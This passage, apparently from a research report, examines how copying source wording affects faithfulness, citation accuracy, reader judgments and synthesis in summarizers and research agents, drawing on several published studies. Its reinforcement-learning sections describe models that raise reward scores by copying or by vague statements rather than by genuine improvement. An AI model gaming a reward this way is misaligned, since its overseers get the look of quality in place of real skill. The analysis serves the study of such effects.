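On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the control models had coverages of 0.50, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.87 and faithfulness scores of 71.8, 79.5, 86.7 and 89.2 percent, respectively. Faithfulness rose about 15 points between coverages of 0.50 and 0.74, but only 2.5 points between 0.74 and 0.87.

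Ladhak and colleagues used the curve to test two earlier methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, because their summaries often contain unsupported details. The other method uses a checker called DAE and trains only on the words of each summary that the checker labels factual. Both methods looked successful compared with a baseline model trained on all the data.

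Loss Truncation, for example, raised faithfulness on Gigaword from 83.3 to 87.2 percent, with a coverage of 0.796. That coverage lies 44 percent of the way from the third control model to the fourth, so the curve predicts 86.67 + 0.44 × 2.50 = 87.8 percent. The method is therefore 0.6 points below the curve. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

| System | Coverage, Gigaword | Judged faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference, Gigaword | Difference, Wikihow |
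|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.761 | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 0.796 | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| DAE | 0.782 | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 0.646 | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 | +1.2 |

The second dataset, Wikihow, pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. The paper's table of control models seems to swap the Wikihow columns for coverage and faithfulness. The differences here assume this swap, which makes them agree with the paper's conclusions. Loss Truncation failed the test on both datasets, and DAE failed on Gigaword but narrowly passed on Wikihow.

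Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by making summaries more extractive. Their own results don't fully support this, because the control curve rises by only 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and Loss Truncation's, while faithfulness rose by 3.8. The baseline was already well below the curve. It is safer to conclude that a model trained on a quarter of the data, with no special method, would have done about as well. With 200 summaries per system, sampling error is also around two points, so a system measured at 0.6 points below the curve could be on it or slightly above it.

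The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own system, generates a summary with each of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that a trained checker accepts as faithful. On Gigaword, its summaries copied less than the baseline's and were slightly more faithful. When human judgments replaced the checker, the chosen summaries reached 98 percent faithfulness with a coverage of only 0.64. The 98 percent is optimistic because the same judgments were used to choose and score the summaries. Even so, the models often produced a faithful summary that copied less, so copying was not the only way to get support.

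The summaries averaged about eight words or fewer, so these values don't apply to research reports, but the method can still be used. A developer could prompt an untrained agent to copy to different degrees and measure its citation precision at each level. The questions and retrieved pages should stay the same across levels, because a page that answers a question directly makes both copying and accurate citation easier. For long reports, the horizontal axis should show coverage that counts only fragments above a minimum length.

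### What a rise in citation precision shows

Suppose that during training an agent's citation precision rises from 70 to 82 percent, and the share of copied sentences doubles. If every sentence has one citation, the numbers could look like this:

| | Copied sentences | Precision, copied | Reworded sentences | Precision, reworded | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 98% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
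| After training | 60% | 98% | 40% | 58% | 82% |

More of the citations now support their sentences, which benefits readers, but the agent is no better at rewording a source accurately. The whole 12-point rise in precision comes from replacing reworded sentences with copied ones. If precision had also risen among reworded sentences, that would suggest the agent had improved at rewording, unless it had started to copy the difficult claims and reword only the easy ones.

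The judge can also contribute to the rise. Durmus and colleagues found that an earlier automatic checker often accepted false sentences that shared many words with the source. A current judge with the same weakness would overrate copied sentences, so people should check a sample of both copied and uncopied sentences.

A control curve from the untrained agent gives a more direct answer. Suppose a prompt makes that agent copy 60 percent of its sentences. If its precision is then 81 percent, training has added one point beyond what copying alone provides, and if its precision is 74 percent, training has added eight points.

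## How copy rates relate to judged quality, readability and synthesis

In Liu and colleagues' study, the search engine that kept closest to its sources also had the lowest perceived utility, but the four engines differed in many other ways. Worledge and colleagues came closer to testing whether copying makes answers less useful, because they had one model present the same source material several times, varying how closely it followed the original wording.

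### One set of quotes, five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems, including five they built, one for each level of their scale. The extractive output was a list of source passages of about 1,000 characters each. For the quoted answer, GPT-4 wrote ten versions from these passages, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then made three separate revisions of that answer without seeing the passages again: one reworded it (paraphrased), one made it more concise (entailed), and one improved it by adding information (abstractive). In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex service looked for citations afterwards. The seventh was Google Gemini as of August and September 2024.

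The 480 questions were ordinary Google searches, searches with an instruction to explain the answer to a third-grader, medical questions from consumers, and multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several sources. Thirty-one annotators rated each answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for perceived utility, meaning how well it addressed the question, how concise it was and whether its style was suitable. They also checked the citations, and the researchers timed how long they took to decide whether the citations fully supported a sentence. No annotator checked citations for the same question at two levels, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

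| System | Average length (words) | Sentences with full support | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

The support figures come from the paper's count of citation failures, which puts Gemini slightly above the 15.0 percent in its main results.

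Perceived utility was more than 200 percent higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for the extractive output, but the share of fully supported sentences was less than half as large. The annotators needed three times as long to check a sentence from GPT-4 with Vertex as one from a quoted answer.

Worledge and colleagues probably calculated the 200 percent figure after shifting the ratings to start at zero. On the original scale of 1 to 3, an average could rise by 200 percent only by going from the lowest mark to the highest. On a shifted scale, a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 is 200 percent, but the same change on the original scale, from 1.5 to 2.5, is only 67 percent.

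Rewording also explains only part of the fall in support. The share of fully supported sentences was only five percentage points lower in entailed answers than in quoted ones. Most of the fall came with GPT-4 with Vertex, which looked for citations after the answer was finished. Gemini's answers were about as fluent and useful as the entailed ones but had far less support. A system can therefore reword its sources heavily and keep most of its citations accurate, as long as it writes from quotes it has already chosen.

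Checking time rose with rewording alone. Paraphrased answers had about the same length and content as quoted ones, but each sentence took over 40 percent longer to check. More citations per sentence also add to the work, but they don't fully explain the checking time. Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those at any of the five levels.

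### When rewording adds nothing

On the multi-hop and medical questions, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones. Only entailed answers, in which GPT-4 could leave material out and draw conclusions, were more useful.

One multi-hop question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four quotes about the films and their directors, and the paraphrased answer repeated the same facts in new words, but neither answered the question. The entailed answer began with "No" and stated each director's nationality. A medical question was how often people with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer consisted of nine quotes, including a description of the test strip, while the entailed answer gave the advice in four sentences.

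Worledge and colleagues looked for faults in quoted answers by reading up to 40 of each kind that had scored below the top mark for utility. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Kind of question | Too long | Facts without the conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Explain to a third-grader | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% |
| Multi-hop | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
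| Medical | 80% | 8% | 0% |

Paraphrasing can correct an unsuitable style. On the third-grader questions, paraphrased answers had higher utility than quoted ones. An answer about the Episcopal Church, for example, dropped words like "bicameral" and "synodical". But paraphrasing doesn't shorten an answer or supply a missing conclusion. For two of the four kinds of question it didn't help readers, even though any copy metric would fall sharply between the quoted and paraphrased answers.

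Across all the questions, paraphrasing seemed to help the weakest answers. When a quoted answer missed the top mark for utility, its paraphrased version got the top mark in 65.4 percent of cases and its entailed version in 89.6 percent. Part of this improvement is probably chance, since an answer with an unusually low rating will often score higher when rated again.

The experiment can't separate the value of a conclusion from the value of brevity. Entailed answers were 27 words shorter than paraphrased ones on average, and annotators had instructions to consider concision. Abstractive answers added information from the model's training, which could raise perceived utility even if that information was wrong, because annotators didn't need to know whether an answer was correct.

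The answers were also far shorter than a research report, and the models are two years old, so the percentages won't apply to current agents. The difference between rewording a fact and drawing a conclusion from it probably still applies, because it depends on what the reader asked for.

Worledge and colleagues recommend different levels for different tasks, such as quotation for lawyers looking for relevant documents and entailed or paraphrased text for simplifying medical records. They also suggest mixing levels within an answer, with quotes for the claims that most need checking. A system that followed this advice would have a higher copy rate than one that reworded everything, and its reports could be better as a result.

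### Ratings of news summaries

If readers disliked copied wording itself, they should prefer summaries with more novel phrases. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) provide a test of this in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They had three systems summarize 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles. The systems were GPT-3, which worked from a prompt, BRIO, which was trained on existing news summaries, and T0, which was trained on many tasks, including summarization. Three people compared the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst. Goyal and colleagues did not define quality for them and asked them to judge as if they were browsing the web.

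| Articles | System | Novel bigrams | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO | 36.2% | 36% | 24% |
| CNN | T0 | 45.2% | 8% | 67% |
| CNN | GPT-3 | 40.7% | 58% | 9% |
| BBC | BRIO | 61.2% | 20% | 56% |
| BBC | T0 | 66.7% | 30% | 29% |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 42.3% | 57% | 15% |

Participants preferred GPT-3's summaries overall in both tests, although GPT-3 copied less than BRIO on the CNN articles and much more than both BRIO and T0 on the BBC articles. T0's summaries had the most novel bigrams in both tests but ranked last in one. The participants' reasons were mostly about content. They complained that T0's CNN summaries were short and included irrelevant details, and that BRIO's BBC summaries contained misleading or incorrect information.

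Length may have helped GPT-3, whose summaries were the longest in both tests (about 68 words for CNN articles, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0). Preferences also varied, and the three people unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30 percent of the articles.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared summaries by six paid freelance writers with summaries by a GPT-3 model. The writers summarized 100 articles in about 50 words each. To control for length, the researchers adjusted the model's prompt until its summaries had the same average length. The writers' summaries had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07, compared with 0.92 and 12.1 for GPT-3's, even though nobody told the writers to avoid the article's wording. In ten pairs of summaries that the researchers analyzed by hand, GPT-3 sometimes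 copied a whole sentence, but the writers never did.

Six annotators then compared the two summaries of every article without knowing who had written them. Overall, they liked GPT-3's summaries as much as the writers'. They judged the reworded summaries more informative only 51.1 percent of the time, although Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had expected those summaries to fit more facts into the same number of words.

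The result of about half is better explained by annotators having opposite preferences than by their having none. Agreement on overall preference was close to zero (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.07), but each annotator fairly consistently preferred one of the two styles. One annotator had also been a writer in the study and had a density of 2.5 in their own summaries, but preferred GPT-3's in 57 percent of pairs, so how people write is not a reliable guide to what they like to read.

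Neither study isolates copying, because the summaries also differ in which facts they include and how accurate they are. Still, both make it unlikely that copied wording alone has a large effect on readers of short news summaries. They are weaker evidence about long reports, because someone who asked for a comparison of 30 sources may mind copying more than someone reading a 50-word summary of one article.

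### Student essays that borrow from sources

In many tests of academic English, students read one or more texts and write an essay about them. Raters of these essays face a problem similar to that of a judge scoring a cited report. *Source text borrowing in an integrated reading/writing assessment* (2012) describes the concern that students who rely heavily on the language of the texts may hide gaps in their own English, so the score doesn't reflect their skill.

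The relationship between borrowing and scores varies between tests. *A close investigation into source use in integrated second language writing tasks* (2012) used questionnaires, interviews and recordings of students thinking aloud. It found differences in how well students with different scores understood the source texts, but not in how they used them. Students drew on the texts to bring ideas together and to get help with the language. In other tests, low-scoring essays have contained more verbatim copying.

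Raters may also disagree about what to penalize. Sami's *Raters’ Perceptions of the Appropriateness of Textual Borrowing in Integrated Writing Tasks* describes earlier research by Weigle and Montee on Georgia State University's English test. The test's raters differed, for example, over how serious it was to quote at length or to make only minimal changes to a passage without citing it.

The raters' disagreement is relevant to research agents, but the scores have little bearing on them because an essay test measures command of English, which isn't in doubt for a current language model. If the only criterion is "good use of sources", each judge has to decide whether a long quotation is careful evidence or a lack of effort. If copying should affect the score, the rubric has to specify which kinds count and how much.

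### Readability

Copied text can be hard to follow when the pieces don't fit together. The fluency marks in Worledge and colleagues' experiment covered misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions. Fluency was lowest for the list of passages, higher for quoted answers and higher still for reworded ones. Most fluency problems in quoted answers came from quotes that didn't fit the grammar around them. For instance, one answer said there would be no further film in a series "as", and the quote that came next continued "but the film never saw the light of day". Of the quoted answers that missed the top mark for fluency, 91.4 percent had a paraphrased version that reached it.

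That system was unusual in having to keep nearly all its words inside quotation marks. A model that can adapt what it copies does much better. In a separate check by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, annotators rated the coherence of GPT-3's summaries at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the freelance writers' summaries. The small difference suggests that GPT-3's extensive copying did little harm. The summaries in the original datasets scored only 3.59. Those from CNN and the Daily Mail began as separate bullet points, so they don't always read as a paragraph.

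In these summaries, all the copied wording came from a single article with one style and one intended audience. A research report may copy sentences from a press release, a medical journal and a forum post. Even if those sentences connect smoothly, the vocabulary can change from one to the next, and some terms may be familiar only to the source's original readers. The third-grader questions show how much unsuitable vocabulary can matter to a reader.

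Copy metrics give only a rough idea of this risk. A 200-word passage with ten copied runs of ten words has the same coverage as one with five runs of twenty words, but it has twice as many places where copied text meets new text. The first passage also has a lower density (5 compared with 10), so it looks less extractive but may be harder to read. Readability needs a separate score from someone who reads the report from beginning to end.

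### Why new wording isn't synthesis

A low copy rate can look like a sign that an agent has digested its sources and brought them together. Two invented sources show why it isn't:

> Source A: In Aldbury, average scores rose by four percent in 2024 after schools banned phones.

> Source B: In Norwick, where schools allowed phones, average scores rose by four percent in 2024.

One report rewords them:

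> Aldbury outlawed mobiles in its classrooms. Exam results there then improved slightly. Norwick let pupils keep theirs. Marks in that town went up a little.

Another quotes them:

> Aldbury's "scores rose by four percent in 2024 after schools banned phones", but "in Norwick, where schools allowed phones, average scores rose by four percent in 2024", so the ban alone probably does not explain the rise.

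| | Reworded list | Comparison with quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, five-word minimum | 0 | 0.68 |
| Density | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Longest copied fragment | 1 word | 14 words |
| Contains a synthesis | No | Yes |

Each sentence in the first report comes from a single source, so the reader has to notice that scores rose equally in both towns. The second report copies 25 of its 37 words, but it also draws a conclusion that neither source states. Its exact quotations make the comparison easier to check because they show that the two figures are the same. The first report obscures this with the phrases "improved slightly" and "went up a little."

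Counting only unmarked copying removes the second report's penalty for marked quotations. Both reports then have a rate of zero, so the rate doesn't show the second report's synthesis.

### Measuring synthesis directly

One approach is to count how many sources a text really uses. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, developed a score for this, which they call dispersion:

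1. A program splits the summary and its sources into short statements.
2. A trained model matches each statement in the summary with source statements that give the same information. The score leaves out statements without a match.
3. The program picks the document that covers the most matched statements, then adds the one that covers the most of what remains, and so on.
4. After each addition, it records the share of matched statements that is still uncovered.

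Write $\text{cov}_k$ for the share that the first $k$ documents cover, and $n$ for the number of documents. The score is

$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-\text{cov}_k)$$

The divisor is 10 for every dataset, so a summary that needs five documents out of twenty scores higher than one that needs two out of three. Some of the published values are higher than this formula can produce, so they seem to be reported at 100 times what it gives.

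| Dataset | Documents per topic | Summary length (words or word pieces) | Dispersion (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

All five datasets contain summaries of several news documents. Summaries in WCEP-10, a version of Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues' dataset, hardly ever need a second document. In nine Multi-News topics with four documents each and statements matched by hand, one document covered 70 percent of the summary and two covered 95 percent. Having or citing many sources is therefore weak evidence that a text combines them.

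Dispersion doesn't depend on new wording. Wolhandler and colleagues also scored five systems on the DUC 2004 topics. See and colleagues' copying network scored highest of the five, at 4.7, while the human summaries scored 7.2.

However, dispersion measures how widely a text draws on its sources, and the two reports on phone bans do so equally. Each source covers half of the matched statements in either report, so both reports get (1 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.05, or 5 on the published scale. The conclusion about the ban doesn't affect the score because it matches neither source on its own. Wolhandler and colleagues found this problem when they applied the score to medical research, where summaries often make statements that follow only from several studies together. The matching model also had trouble with technical abbreviations, such as "QT" for quadriceps tendon.

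*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) measured whether a summary reflects the overall balance of its sources. In the main test, a system summarized about 27 reviews of each film, and a separate model estimated how positive the summary was. The researchers compared these estimates with the share of reviews that were positive according to Rotten Tomatoes. In a second test, they removed increasing numbers of the positive reviews, and then of the negative ones, to see whether the summaries changed accordingly.

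| Writer | Correlation, all reviews | Correlation, some reviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.836 | – |
| QT | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| AceSum | 0.439 | 0.420 |

QT groups similar sentences and copies representative ones without writing any of its own, so nearly all its text matches the reviews. Even so, it came second among the systems in the first test and had the highest correlation in the second. GPT-4 fell behind when reviews were missing, and DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may remember the published summaries from training. GPT-4 also wrote about four times as much as the staff, which may have helped it in the first test.

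A summary made of copied sentences can evidently be balanced, but it may still not synthesize its sources. For example, a summary with three copied sentences of praise and one complaint can match the critics' average without ever stating that most critics liked the film. DeYoung and colleagues didn't test QT on their other dataset, reviews of clinical trials, because those summaries are written very differently from the trial reports.

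For the clinical trials, the systems had to convey whether a treatment had a significant effect across all the evidence. The program that extracted this conclusion from each summary agreed with the statistical result for only 68.6 percent of the summaries written by human experts, so it can't rank systems with much confidence. Any measure of this kind needs a reliable way to extract the conclusion from the text.

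DeYoung and colleagues also put the same reviews in up to 100 different orders. The order changed how positive most systems' summaries were, though the critics' overall opinion stayed the same. Choosing among several drafts reduced errors. When PRIMERA generated five varied summaries and a program picked the one closest to the expected verdict, the correlation rose from 0.780 to 0.880.

The order and removal tests would suit research agents well. A developer could give the agent's final writer the same pages in several orders and check that the report's conclusion stays the same, or remove most of the evidence on one side and check that the conclusion changes when it should. These tests work better for questions with a clear direction, such as whether a policy reduced crime, than for general overviews.

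A more direct test can be based on the definition of synthesis. For each claim, a judge would decide whether the cited sources together support it and whether any one of them does so alone. A claim would count as synthesis if the sources support it only in combination. For example, if one page names a person's mother and another names the mother's father, a sentence naming the person's maternal grandfather needs both pages.

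Compound sentences have to be split first, or joining two unrelated facts with "and" would count as synthesis. The judge also has to accept reasonable conclusions, because the sentence about the phone ban doesn't strictly follow from the two sources. Long reports require many checks, since a claim with five citations needs six. Checking only a sample of claims from each report would reduce that number.

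### What judges of long reports reward

Benchmarks for research agents usually have a language model score the reports, after checking that its scores resemble those of human experts. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* describes one such check. The researchers had Qwen DeepResearch answer 120 queries, and three experts scored each report for quality, redundancy and factuality. The researchers then adjusted the judging model's instructions until its scores were close to the experts' averages. They also collected three reports per query from different models and asked experts to rank them.

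None of the three scores measures wording shared with sources. The adjustment could also miss a bias toward or against copying. All 120 reports came from one agent. If its copy rate varied little, a judge could match the experts on every report and still disagree with them about a system that copies much more. Agreement on the reports that guided the adjustments is also weaker evidence than agreement on new ones.

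Older automatic scores were biased against new wording. Goyal and colleagues found that systems with more novel wording generally got lower scores, even from methods that compared a summary only with its article. Two such methods rated GPT-3 below BRIO on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where GPT-3 used more new wording, and above it on the BBC dataset, where it used less. People preferred GPT-3's summaries of both CNN and BBC articles. Current judges work differently and may not share this bias, but this needs testing.

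None of these studies correlates copy rates with a language-model judge's scores on long reports, so they don't show whether such judges give higher scores to reports that copy more. The closest figures come from human ratings of short answers. Across the four search engines Liu and colleagues studied, the correlation between similarity to sources and perceived utility is −0.86. Without Bing Chat it is about −0.25, but three engines are too few for that value to mean much.

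Even a strong correlation across many systems wouldn't show how copying affects the score of a single system. Suppose two agents write reports that a judge marks out of 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | Copy rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, reports with less copying | 10% | 7.0 |
| Agent A, reports with more copying | 20% | 7.4 |
| Agent B, reports with less copying | 40% | 5.0 |
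| Agent B, reports with more copying | 50% | 5.4 |

Within each agent, reports with more copying score higher. Agent B copies more than agent A and scores lower, but this may be because it is a weaker model that finds worse sources, not because the judge penalizes copying. If a developer trained either agent on this judge's scores, the pattern within that agent would matter, so copying could increase.

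A correlation within one agent can also mislead, so the comparison should be between answers that copy different amounts but share the same questions and retrieved pages, as in a control curve. Worledge and colleagues nearly do this with their quoted and paraphrased answers, but people rated those answers, which were under 100 words long.

Changing only the wording gives the clearest test of whether the judge favors source wording. A developer could have a model reword the copied sentences in finished reports, without adding, removing or reordering claims, and have the judge score both versions. People would need to check that the meaning hadn't changed. If the originals score higher on average, either the judge favors source wording or the rewording made the text worse. Human readers should compare a sample of the same pairs to help tell which.

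## What reinforcement learning has done to copy rates

If a judge gives copied text even slightly higher scores, training a model on those scores should make it copy more. The clearest measurement of this predates research agents. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write summaries that people would prefer, and it learned to copy whole sentences.

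### Training on human choices

The texts were Reddit posts from TL;DR and news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, cut to at most 500 tokens. Training combined three activities:

1. The model wrote four summaries of a text, and a hired labeler picked the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and gave each summary a score.
3. Reinforcement learning changed the summarizer so that its summaries scored higher.

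The labelers kept judging new summaries as the model changed, and made 60,000 choices for each dataset. Ziegler and colleagues ran this training separately on the original GPT-2, which had no training in summarization, and on a supervised version, which had first learned to imitate the human-written summaries in the dataset.

Each cell in the table gives the result for TL;DR first, then for CNN/Daily Mail. Dashes stand for values that the paper shows only in a chart.

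| Model | Sentences copied whole | Summaries that begin with the source's first three words | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | 1.3% / 10.4% | 6 / 6 |
| GPT-2 with reinforcement learning | 71% / 98% | 28.3% / 77.6% | 26 / 29 |
| Supervised model | – | 1.5% / 9.4% | 8 / 19 |
| Supervised model with reinforcement learning | 6% / 30% | 7.9% / 16.6% | 11 / 20 |

Reinforcement learning increased copying whichever model training started from, but the increase was far larger with plain GPT-2. The model trained from GPT-2 copied selectively, repeating the opening words of only 0.2 percent of Reddit posts that began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". GPT-2 also skipped greetings before this training, so the reward model may have taught it only to copy.

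Ziegler and colleagues judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries per model and dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source text supported every statement in it. In their prose, they give the copying model's accuracy as 90 and 95 percent, but their counts of 26 and 29 out of 30 are 87 and 97 percent. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap between 26 and 11.

Accuracy rose sharply only where models came to rely mainly on copying. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training increased the number of accurate summaries out of 30 by three on TL;DR and by one on CNN/Daily Mail. Summaries from this combined training used more of the model's own wording, and they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

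### Why the labelers chose copies

Three labelers compared the finished systems by judging two summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote decided the winner. The table shows how often the first summary in each pair won.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model against human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Copying model against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
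| Copying model against supervised model with reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Copying model against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The text's first three sentences against human-written summary | 97% | 89% |

Labelers easily preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people, but they preferred the output of a program that always copies the first three sentences to the model's. These labelers followed the same instructions as the ones in training, so the results show that the model learned what labelers chose, which may not be what makes a good summary.

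Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some sentences before reinforcement learning, and because those sentences were accurate, the training reinforced copying.

The other explanation is that some labelers used copying as a shortcut, since comparing a summary with an article takes time, while spotting a copied sentence takes seconds. This would explain why the labelers rejected human-written summaries so often, which a preference for accuracy would not. Because labels arrived continuously during training, the researchers had trouble checking the labels' quality and missed the problem. On TL;DR, the researchers agreed with the labelers' choice among four summaries only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

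However, the human-written summaries were at a disadvantage because their writers had the whole article, while the labelers saw at most the first 500 tokens. A true statement from further down would have looked unsupported. The result also conflicts with the 2023 study, in which annotators liked summaries that GPT-3 had largely copied from the source about as much as reworded ones by freelance writers. The freelancers worked to a brief and knew what the summaries were for, so the 2019 labelers may have been rejecting poor summaries as much as new wording.

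ROUGE, an automatic score of word overlap with the human-written summary, was highest for the supervised model with reinforcement learning. That model averaged 12.5 on TL;DR and 31.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 11.2 and 28.7 for the copying model. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have picked the first model, which copied less and made many more false statements.

Research agents now usually learn from language-model judges. Boredom doesn't affect these judges as it can human labelers, but both explanations can still apply. A rubric can omit copying, as the labelers' instructions did, and copied sentences are the easiest for any judge to match with their sources.

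### Why the starting model mattered

The training reward included a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of text $x$. The starting model writes that summary with probability $\rho$, and the model in training writes it with probability $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The policy that maximizes this reward is

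$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If copied summaries score $\Delta$ higher than reworded ones, ideal training multiplies the odds of copying by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Ziegler and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for CNN/Daily Mail. With that $\beta$, if $\Delta$ is 0.5, or half a standard deviation of the scores, the odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. The final copy rate still depends on the starting rate. With the same reward and penalty, a model that starts by copying one summary in ten ends up copying 94 percent of them, while one that starts at one in a thousand ends up at 13 percent.

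This explanation is incomplete. For TL;DR, $\beta$ was 0.03, so the same $\Delta$ would multiply the odds by about 17 million. Both models should therefore have copied nearly everything, but the one that began with supervised training copied only 6 percent of its sentences. Real training evidently stopped well short of the ideal policy, as it also did in a test that Ziegler and colleagues ran with a known reward.

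Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that a model produces, so a model that rarely copies is rarely rewarded for copying. Labelers also see few summaries that copy, so the reward model may never learn that labelers would have liked them.

### How a support reward favors copying

This effect can occur without human labelers. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model for supported statements, the share of copied words in its answers nearly doubled.

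Let $s$ be the share of sentences that a model copies. The sources support a share $a$ of its copied sentences and a share $b$ of its reworded ones. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, then

$$\text{Reward} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b = b + s\,(a-b)$$

The model can raise this reward by rewording more accurately, which increases $b$, or by copying more, which increases $s$. If $a$ is 0.98, $b$ is 0.70 and the model copies 30 percent of its sentences, the reward is 0.784. Copying 60 percent would raise it to 0.868. To reach 0.868 without extra copying, the model would have to raise $b$ to 0.82. Rewording that accurately requires a better understanding of the sources, whereas the text to copy is already in the model's context.

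The pressure to copy is proportional to $a - b$. It was large for GPT-2, which paraphrased badly, and it should shrink as models improve. It would disappear if reworded sentences were as well supported as copied ones. Current systems don't seem to have reached that point. Pham and colleagues' result is from 2026, and many claims by frontier models failed Onweller and colleagues' factual check, though some failed because the model cited the wrong page.

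An entailment reward has the same bias toward copying. It uses a model that estimates whether a statement follows from a source, and a copied sentence always does. Vague statements can also earn the reward easily. "Inspectors found a problem with a bridge" follows from the earlier passage about Harrow Street but shares little of its wording. A model trained on entailment alone could drift toward vague sentences like this one and still have a low copy rate.

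### Paying for new wording

The obvious remedy is to reward novelty too, for example with a bonus based on the novel n-gram ratio. Whether it helps depends on how the two rewards combine. If every reworded sentence gets a bonus of $\lambda$, whether or not a source supports it, then with the numbers above a copied sentence receives an average reward of 0.98 and a reworded one receives 0.70 + $\lambda$. With a bonus of 0.3, rewording receives a slightly higher reward than copying. If the model then rewords everything, the share of supported sentences falls from 78.4 to 70 percent.

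The bonus could instead go only to supported sentences. A reworded sentence would then be worth 0.70 × (1 + $\lambda$), and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.4 before rewording scored higher than copying. An invented statistic would get no reward. The overall share of supported sentences would still fall at first, because the model is worse at rewording than at copying, but training would also push it to reword accurately.

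Light edits can defeat both versions. With a bonus based on 5-grams, the reworded sentence about closing hospitals would collect the whole amount.

In the 2019 results, the supervised model with reinforcement learning copied few whole sentences, for reasons unrelated to any novelty bonus, but about half of its 60 checked summaries contained an unsupported statement. This can happen when a model avoids copying before it can paraphrase. Penalizing copying alone would not have fixed that model's underlying problem.

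### A citation reward for a research agent

Shao and colleagues' agent is a more recent example. Its citation reward is 0.6 times the average $F_1$ of the claims plus 0.4 times the share of valid citations. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision here measures only whether the cited snippets are relevant. The table applies this scoring to sentences about the Harrow Street bridge, using marks a reasonable judge might give.

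| Cited sentence | Recall | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without quotation marks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct free paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase with one wrong detail | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Synthesis that goes slightly beyond its sources | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrase that the source doesn't support | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct paraphrase earns full marks, just like a copy, but there are more ways to get it wrong. If all citations are valid, a report of four copied sentences gets a reward of 1. Replacing one of them with the synthesis lowers the average $F_1$ to 0.92 and the reward to 0.95, even though the synthesis is the only statement in either report that a reader couldn't have found on a single page.

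That difference of 0.05 matters because training compares eight reports on the same question and favors the better ones. The rubric can outweigh it if a criterion requires comparisons or conclusions.

Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for about a third of the training. They switched it off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving results and slowed training. When citation performance later dropped, they switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000, the end of the run.

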